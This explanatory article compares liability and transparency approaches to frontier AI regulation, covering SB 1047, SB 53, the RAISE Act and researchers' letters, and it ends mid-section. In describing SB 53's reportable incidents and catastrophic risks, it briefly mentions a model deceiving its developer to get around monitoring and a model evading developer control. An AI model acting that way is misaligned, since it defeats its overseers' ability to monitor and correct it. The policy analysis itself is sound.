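# Why AI researchers backed transparency bills in 2025 after SB 1047 failed

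## What is the difference between a liability bill and a transparency bill?

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address the danger that the most powerful AI models could cause a catastrophe or help someone else to cause one. They apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the largest models. SB 1047 would have made these companies liable for catastrophic harm that they had not taken reasonable care to prevent. In August 2024, computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish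 their safety practices and report serious incidents. Three of the letter's four signatories supported SB 53, although it required less than the bill they had called the minimum. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it in a July release from Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors, and Russell urged Newsom to sign it in *What They Are Saying*, a September release from Wiener's office.

Backing transparency bills after SB 1047 failed may have been a retreat, but how much the researchers gave up depends on what each kind of bill can do. A liability bill works mainly by making a developer pay if it failed in a duty of care and serious harm followed, while a transparency bill works mainly by making a developer publish its safety practices and report incidents. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener described his SB 1047 as a liability law, which "didn't fly", and his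 SB 53 as largely a transparency law.

### How liability changes a developer's behavior

A liability rule gives a developer a reason to be careful now because it may have to pay later. The rule comes from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's conduct has injured them. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury resulted in a loss that money can compensate.

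*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company releases a powerful model without checking how criminals might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Duty is easy to establish, because American law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Breach depends on what a sensible developer would have done, which a court would judge from expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. Causation is harder to prove. The victims may never learn that an AI model was involved. If they do, the company can argue that the criminal's act broke the chain between its carelessness and their loss. Courts tend to accept that argument only when the misuse was unforeseeable,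 which is hard for AI companies to argue because they have publicly warned about misuse.

Strict liability removes the question of breach, so someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite pays for the resulting injuries however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way, because he thinks they examine too little in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed so large a car. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests and then releases a model whose safeguards its engineers know to be weak would probably escape a negligence claim, because the court would not consider whether the model should have been released at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay. But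 van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are very reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. A legislature could add frontier AI itself, but SB 1047 kept the reasonable care standard, as the four professors stressed in their letter.

In an ordinary tort case, the injured person sues. SB 1047 would have given the state attorney general the power to enforce its duties by seeking penalties, damages and court orders, in some cases before anyone was hurt. A public official doesn't need an injured client or have to gather victims from many places, but enforcement then depends on one office's choice to act. Private suits run through many courts, which van der Merwe and colleagues think are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that a private right of action, a clause letting individuals sue under a statute, is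 very hard to get through a legislature.

Some bills offer companies a safe harbor, which protects them from certain lawsuits in return for meeting a set standard. Under California's SB 813, another 2025 bill, a developer would have had civil immunity for harm from an AI model that an approved private body had certified, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called that bill pragmatic in *Open Letter*, which Russell and Lessig also signed. A safe harbor appeals to companies because they know in advance what the law requires, but victims bear the risk that the standard is too low. Courts ordinarily treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability, whereas a safe harbor makes it sufficient.

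### When a company cannot pay

Some scholars reduce negligence to a formula, P × L > B. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less (B) than the potential loss (L) multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that loss (P). The definition is contested, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, but it shows clearly how liability deters carelessness and where that deterrence fails.

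Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls by $50 million, from $100 million to $50 million. That reduction is larger than the cost of the precaution, so leaving it out is careless.

If the company can pay at most $3 billion before it goes bankrupt, spending $20 million would reduce its expected payout by only $15 million, from $30 million to $15 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend the money, although doing so would make society as a whole $30 million better off.

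This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, the figure is still $15 million if the court makes the company pay only for harm the precaution would have prevented, since the precaution removes half of the original 1% risk. If the court instead made a careless company pay for any catastrophe, the full $30 million would be at stake, and the precaution would be worth buying. The result therefore depends on the company's assets and on how courts handle causation, which is the hardest element to prove in AI cases.

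Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Beyond $3 billion, a bigger disaster costs the company no more money, because harms of $10 billion and $100 billion would both bankrupt it. Its managers may still care a great deal about preventing the bigger disaster, but liability law gives them no extra reason to.

This gap leads some people, Bengio among them, to propose compulsory insurance. If the law required $10 billion of cover, an insurer would need a premium of at least $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution would again save the company $50 million, and the saving would come every year through a lower premium instead of depending on a lawsuit that may never come. This works only if the insurer can see whether the company took the precaution. If it can't, insurance makes matters worse, because the insurer now bears even the $3 billion that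 the company had at stake, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could still make frontier developers more careful on balance, but only under a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and encourages a specialized insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

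The nuclear industry is the usual model. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance and strict liability up to a cap set well above what a developer could pay. Weil objects that a cap helps compensate victims but does little to prevent the worst disasters. He would add punitive damages after near misses, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. He concedes that this works only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 near misses for each uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there were only ten, the damages would probably not lead a developer to guard against the most extreme risks.

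### How transparency changes a developer's behavior

A transparency bill requires a developer to publish its safety framework, which is its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Customers, investors, reporters and legislators can then compare the plan with what rivals promise. Wiener acknowledges that under SB 53 a company may admit that it has no plan, but he told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he expected few if any to do so, because of the backlash.

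SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it, because a company that only had to publish a framework could ignore it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents listed in the law, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state, usually within 15 days. Often only employees know whether a company does what its framework says, so SB 53 also protects staff who work on these risks when they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

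The slowest effect of a transparency bill is on later rules. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. After some years of these reports, a legislature that cannot yet define a reasonable precaution may be able to. Courts might also learn from the published frameworks, which document industry practice. They already treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence.

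Liability can reduce transparency. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on developers to find them. The paper calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce these risks before harm occurs, rather than disclosure alone.

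The $20 million precaution shows how much a transparency law relies on publicity. Under SB 53, a developer that promised the precaution in its framework and then skipped it would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Breaking the promise would be cheaper than keeping it unless the attorney general could prove about twenty violations. A developer that never made the promise would face no penalty. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments and no minimum that the commitments must reach. A company that discovers a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the law to reduce it. The group opposed SB 53 as a national standard but still considered the law a good first step.

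### Real bills mix the two

SB 1047 included many transparency requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to publish a redacted safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, combined disclosure with a duty not to release models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

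SB 53 also does not abolish liability. According to Senator Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves existing rights and remedies in place, and its findings state that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". A victim can still sue for negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI. The labels "liability bill" and "transparency bill" therefore describe what each bill emphasizes. SB 1047 would have added a written duty of care aimed at catastrophes, with a public official to enforce it.

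### Timeline

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- August 7, 2024: Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell send their letter, which they share exclusively with TIME.
- August 28–29, 2024: The California Assembly and Senate pass SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group).
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, by the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025); the early version has no reporting requirements.
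- March 2025: The Working Group publishes a draft report.
- April 29, 2025: The California Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 813, the safe harbor bill.
- May 28, 2025: The California Senate passes the early version of SB 53.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- June 17, 2025: The Working Group publishes its final report, which favors a "trust, but verify" approach.
- Early July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules, a form of preemption (federal action that blocks state law), as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports.
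- July 9, 2025: Wiener announces amendments that turn SB 53 into a transparency bill, and Hinton and Bengio endorse it.
- September 12–13, 2025: The Assembly passes SB 53, and the Senate agrees to the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and the state's legislators agree on a weaker text of the RAISE Act.
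- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.

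## What did researchers argue when they backed SB 1047 in 2024?

SB 1047 changed while researchers were defending it. Their best-known letter dates from August 7, 2024, eight days before Wiener softened the bill's standard of care and its penalties. A longer letter, with about 80 signatories, defended the softened version and discussed liability at far greater length.

### What the final bill required

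The California Legislature's final text covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A RAND researcher told TIME in June 2024 that no existing model qualified. A company that fine-tuned another company's model, or trained it further on new data, took on the bill's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

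The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Damage on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity. The computer worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' example did millions of dollars of damage, which would have been far below the bill's threshold.

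Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. A court would therefore have had to consider whether the company should have released the model at all, a question Weil thinks courts neglect in ordinary negligence cases.

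From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing the remaining risks. Whistleblower protections would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, even if the company had broken no law, and even if the dangerous model was too small for the bill's other rules.

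The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer. The bill gave the public no right to sue, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those penalties were $10 million and $30 million. A $10 million penalty alone would not have made the $20 million precaution discussed earlier worth buying, but the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

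To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that followed a good protocol could still have lost in court.

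The bill also tried to stop companies from avoiding payment. It would have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers, and required courts to make affiliated companies pay if they had unreasonably structured themselves to escape liability. But it didn't require insurance, so a developer could still have been unable to pay damages.

### How the August amendments narrowed the bill

Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. These mattered most:

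| | Before August 15 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Yearly statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general and an existing agency |
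| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions and sent to the attorney general |

The change from assurance to reasonable care made the duty easier to meet, because it applied to what the company did instead of how its model would behave. Developers find it hard to give assurances about a technology that still surprises them. The change also brought the bill into line with ordinary negligence law.

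In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus makes the amendments sound like a serious defeat. He thought that the state could now use the bill only after something very bad had happened, and that rich companies might easily defeat the reasonable care standard. He was too pessimistic on the first point, because the attorney general could still seek penalties for an imminent threat and ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. But Calvin acknowledged that the bar for such an order is high.

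Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish documents that would previously have gone only to the state, and auditors had to follow binding rules instead of optional guidance. The amended bill relied more on public disclosure and on developers' liability after a disaster. Anthropic had requested the shift toward liability in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The company wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes and to drop enforcement before any harm occurred.

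### The letter of August 7

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell were describing the stricter version of SB 1047 when they called it the bare minimum, but they presented even that version as mild. It created no licensing system, companies would not need a government agency's permission to train or release a model, and they would assess their own risks. The professors wrote that the bill didn't "even" hold companies strictly liable if a catastrophe occurred. The word "even" suggests that they would have considered strict liability a fair demand, but they didn't argue for it.

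The professors who backed the bill argued mainly that the risks were large and that voluntary promises could not be trusted. They warned that AI might help attackers damage infrastructure or develop weapons, possibly within years, and that AI agents acting without human direction would add to the danger. They admitted that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of these risks, but considered them probable and serious enough to justify safety testing. They pointed out that governments and industry had made aircraft and medicines safe through deliberate effort, and they blamed Boeing's failures on regulators who had let the company regulate itself.

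Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied that if so, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. This comes close to an argument for liability, since a company that is sure there will be no disaster expects to pay no damages. But it would still have to pay for audits, paperwork and lawyers, so it could object to the bill without believing in the danger.

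The professors disputed the claim that the bill would drive startups out of California, arguing that few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. Large companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state. The professors also noted that the big developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions, and that the rules in Europe and China were stricter. They endorsed the whistleblower protections more strongly than any other provision, citing employees' accounts of reckless development.

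The professors warned that removing the bill's "basic measures" would be a historic mistake. After the amendments, all four signed the longer letter supporting the weaker text. They may have thought the basic measures had survived, or they may have accepted less than their own minimum a year before SB 53. Neither letter mentions the amendments, so the letters alone don't show which.

### The longer letter's case for liability

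Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, gave liability a section of its own. The signatories included at least five law professors. The letter has no date, but it describes the developer's duty as reasonable care, a standard that entered the bill on August 15. According to the letter, a developer could be financially responsible for damages only if all of the following were true:

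- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million of damage or an equally grave harm, through weapons, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that the model carried out autonomously.
- The model exceeded both size thresholds.
- A search engine, a weak AI model or public information could not have taken the model's place and led to the same harm.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of such an outcome.

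Apart from the thresholds, these are roughly the elements of a negligence claim. The list somewhat understates the bill's scope, because the attorney general could also seek a penalty for a violation that injured one person or posed an imminent threat. But it does show that a developer would not have had to pay every time someone misused its model.

The signatories argued first that developers bear some responsibility for what they create, even when they intend no harm, and that in a free market liability gives them an incentive to act on it. Companies were under great pressure to release models quickly, they said, and a careful company would lose ground to a careless one unless the law required both to take care. The signatories also liked the flexibility of the bill's reasonable care standard. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, so developers would have to update their methods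 as the science improved.

They also argued that liability could stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe too high. This is true only if lawsuits cost little and courts reliably clear careful companies. An open model might be worth $500 million to outside researchers and startups but only $10 million to the company that gives it away. If the company expects $20 million in legal costs and mistaken judgments even after taking every sensible precaution, it will withhold the model despite believing it is safe. A company that couldn't pay a judgment, by contrast, may release a model that it should have withheld.

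The signatories also argued that the bill was not a legal novelty, because tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and co-author of *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also told Marcus that, on liability, the bill mostly clarified what was probably already the law. If he was right, companies that objected to the duty of care were already largely under that duty. Ramakrishnan still saw value in the clarification, because the law can't deter people who don't know that it applies to them.

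Finally, the signatories argued that the cost of a disaster should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent it, instead of on the victims. Some opponents wanted to put all liability on the "application layer", the businesses and people who put a model to use. The signatories agreed that those users should answer for the risks they create, but asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage. The threat of a lawsuit will not stop a criminal who has no regard for the law and probably couldn't pay for the damage anyway. The developer can test the model beforehand, add safeguards or decide not to release it. That is a good reason for the developer to share the liability, although a weaker one if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse.

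### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in TIME that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology (Ng, 2024). He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He pointed out that the motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so lawmakers regulate blenders and not motors. He praised a US Senate bill against deepfake pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews.

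This argument is sensible for most harms, since whether a model is dangerous in a hospital depends largely on how the hospital uses it, but it is weaker against SB 1047. The amended bill, which the Assembly had already passed when Ng wrote, required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. AI developers can also test for dangerous abilities, whereas a motor maker can do little to make its product useless to bomb-makers. At an international summit in Seoul, leading developers had promised to set limits on severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to release a model that they couldn't keep within those limits. The academic supporters quoted that promise and argued that it should not be optional.

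More seriously, nobody could say with confidence what reasonable care required. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby opposed to the bill, reported a statement in which researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford criticized the "unscientific nature" of AI risk forecasting. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final text required companies only to consider such guidance, but this did not clarify what the duty required.

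Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that uncertainty would make companies copy one another. In a comment attached to the veto letter, he wrote that doing what everyone else did would be the safest way to avoid a lawsuit, and that new approaches to safety would suffer. He had some grounds for this, because under the bill courts would have compared each company's protocol with those of rival developers. But courts would also have considered whether the protocol was better than the others and how thoroughly the company had investigated the risks, so companies would have had some reason to improve.

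The academic supporters argued that the law could impose requirements before the science had matured. Developers were already evaluating their models, they said, and a flexible standard could develop along with the methods. That answers the objection that the law would soon be out of date, but a flexible standard left unclear what would be enough to comply at the time, which companies had good reason to want to know.

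### Would the bill have harmed open models and academic research?

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone can download, study and modify them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the bill would discourage developers from doing this. *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024) argued that developers could not predict every use of their models, and that liability for misuse would make them defensive. Li also feared that a required "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that someone else could delete, and that students and academics, who have far less data and computing power than companies, would lose the models they study.

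Bengio (2024) replied to Li nine days later in Fortune, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Wiener's office helped arrange the piece. Li's startup had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. Bengio pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, an exception meant for open-source developers. The bill's final text supports him, since it did not require developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and controlled.

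Bengio said he had supported open source all his life but didn't think it was always good. People were using one open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. This violated the developer's terms of use, but the developer could not take the model back. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, rather than leaving the decision to the most reckless company.

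He answered the objection about shutdown better than the one about research. Universities were far below the $100 million threshold, as Li acknowledged, but she was mainly concerned about the models that companies give them. If liability persuaded Meta to stop releasing its largest models, exempting universities would not restore their access to those models. The academic supporters accepted that the bill might make companies think harder about releases, and said this "would not be a bad thing". Many of them used open models every day, but they thought some future models might be too dangerous to release, just as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a line of research isn't worth the risk.

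The opponents believed that the bill would make AI less safe. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* warned that it would stifle open-source AI. The Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia headed the list of 228 signatories, many of whom were founders, executives and investors. Gonzalez added that safety research depends on open models. The Stanford professor Surya Ganguli, another signatory, asked Newsom to regulate how AI is used rather than make people afraid to release models. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases its Llama models openly. The Nation (2024) reported that in June he had asked whether the bill would "spell the end" of California's technology industry.

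The opponents also had some support from a federal agency. Lofgren's letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the risks of open-weight models and advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for the time being. SB 1047 didn't ban open release, but it would have made releasing a very powerful open model legally riskier. The two sides disagreed about whether that was a drawback of the bill or part of its purpose. The answer depended on how dangerous the next models would be, which neither side could prove in 2024.

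Li was most alarmed that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Lessig replied, in an op-ed excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), that nobody would reject a wildfire bill for failing to address floods. California's legislature was considering roughly 50 AI bills that year, some of them on deepfakes. Marcus agreed with the critics that the bill was too narrow, but backed it as a start.

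### Was liability central to the researchers' case?

The longer letter had a section on liability, and its signatories raised the subject again when they defended the bill's effect on open models. The August 7 letter discusses liability mostly to reassure readers that the bill did not go as far as strict liability. Bengio's reply to Li does not mention liability by name. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell signed both letters, so the difference in emphasis between them does not reflect a split between researchers who wanted liability and researchers who didn't.

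Timing explains some of the difference between the two letters. The August 7 letter defended a bill that included a new regulator and penalties that did not depend on harm. Both were gone by the time of the longer letter, and the bill relied more on what would happen after a disaster. The letters also answered different critics. The first responded to investors who called the risks imaginary and the bill a threat to startups. The second argued against a proposal to exempt model developers from all liability, so it had to explain why they should have any.

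Other supporters also emphasized different parts of the bill. Marcus described SB 1047 as primarily a liability bill and thought it might be most useful as a deterrent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did "remarkably little" and began his summary with the safety plan and the whistleblower protections.

The two letters and Bengio's op-ed all demanded that safety promises become legal duties. Liability was one way to enforce those duties, and how much the researchers discussed it depended on whom they were answering. But their case needed some form of enforcement. Bengio praised the bill for relying on companies' own assessments of risk, and in the next paragraph he wrote that companies must not "grade their own homework". Those positions are compatible only if someone outside the company can check its assessments and penalize it for bad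 ones. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked companies' work, and the attorney general could have sued careless companies.

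## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and what of SB 1047 is missing?

California's SB 53 omits the yearly audits and the duty of care that SB 1047 would have imposed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The version that takes effect in January 2027 has no such bar and borrows most of its wording from SB 53.

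### Which developers and risks does SB 53 cover?

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup that earned little but spent $200 million training a model of this size would have had to obey the whole bill. Under SB 53, the same startup has only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. The civil penalties section covers only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the startup for ignoring those duties.

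Most of the act concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
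- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people could have found in much the same form without an AI model. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

SB 1047's damage threshold was half as high. Damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could also count as critical harm under that bill if a model gave the criminals precise instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so this part of the definition excludes attacks by hackers who use a model for advice, however much damage they cause.

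### What must a developer publish and report?

A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker promise up to a month after the company adopts it.

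Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A smaller company only has to give basic product information, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the act does not require it to hire any.

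Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the full safety protocol on request, but SB 53 contains no such right.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on models a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this use. SB 1047 restricted risky internal use but didn't require regular updates.

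A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
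- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if it has caused no harm. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt, when the state might still be able to act.

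SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. SB 1047 would have protected a much wider group. Under SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

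### Can a developer declare that it has no safety policy?

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which it defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Wiener, who wrote the act, said on *Scaling Laws* that a company may admit to having no safety plan, but a large developer that did so would not meet the requirement as worded. The attorney general could treat the admission as a failure to publish a compliant document and seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

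Wiener was closer to the truth about what a framework has to contain. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but the act sets no minimum for any of them. A company could probably write that it doesn't use outside evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on September 11, describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risks. The word "whether" supports Wiener. A court that took it literally might accept a framework saying that the developer does nothing about any of the ten subjects, although the court would have to explain how such a document could be a protocol for managing risk.

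A company is therefore less likely to be penalized for a vague framework than for having none. A vague framework is also safer for the company because it contains few promises that the attorney general could accuse it of breaking. Wiener's remark is fully true of frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, since they aren't required to have a framework.

### What did legislators cut from SB 53 between July and September 2025?

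SB 53 became a transparency bill on July 8, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened it eight days later. In its analysis for the July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the committee proposed yearly audits by outsiders, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. These audits would have checked only whether a company was following its own protocol, whereas SB 1047's auditors would also have examined whether it had met the bill's duties of care.

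The audit requirement was gone by September 5. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes since July, which it attributes to the concerns of the bill's opponents. Comparing the two analyses shows how much the most important ones mattered:

- **Penalties.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- **Incidents.** In July, any theft of model weights was reportable. In September, only a theft that led to death or bodily injury was.
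- **Internal use.** Companies would have had to publish their assessments of the risk from models they used internally. Now they send confidential summaries to the state.
- **Company size.** The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- **Smaller models.** The disclosure rules no longer cover a large developer's models below 10²⁶ operations, although the whistleblower rules still do.
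- **Whistleblowers.** Contractors lost their protection.
- **False statements.** A company can now defend a false statement about its risks by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that it was reasonable at the time.

The committee's list leaves out one requirement that was dropped from the bill. Under the July text, a developer could release a model despite a catastrophic risk, but it had to publish its reasons. SB 1047 was meant to prevent such releases. The final act requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. The committee had also wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the final act does not require this.

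Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that number to 50. The final text also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, while the July 8 text required them only to write, implement and publish their protocols. The Assembly passed the final version on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan.

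### What did the RAISE Act require when New York's legislature passed it?

The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the New York Legislature passed it in June 2025, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also covered models trained using a larger model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. A company was a large developer, regardless of its revenue, if it had trained at least one covered model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

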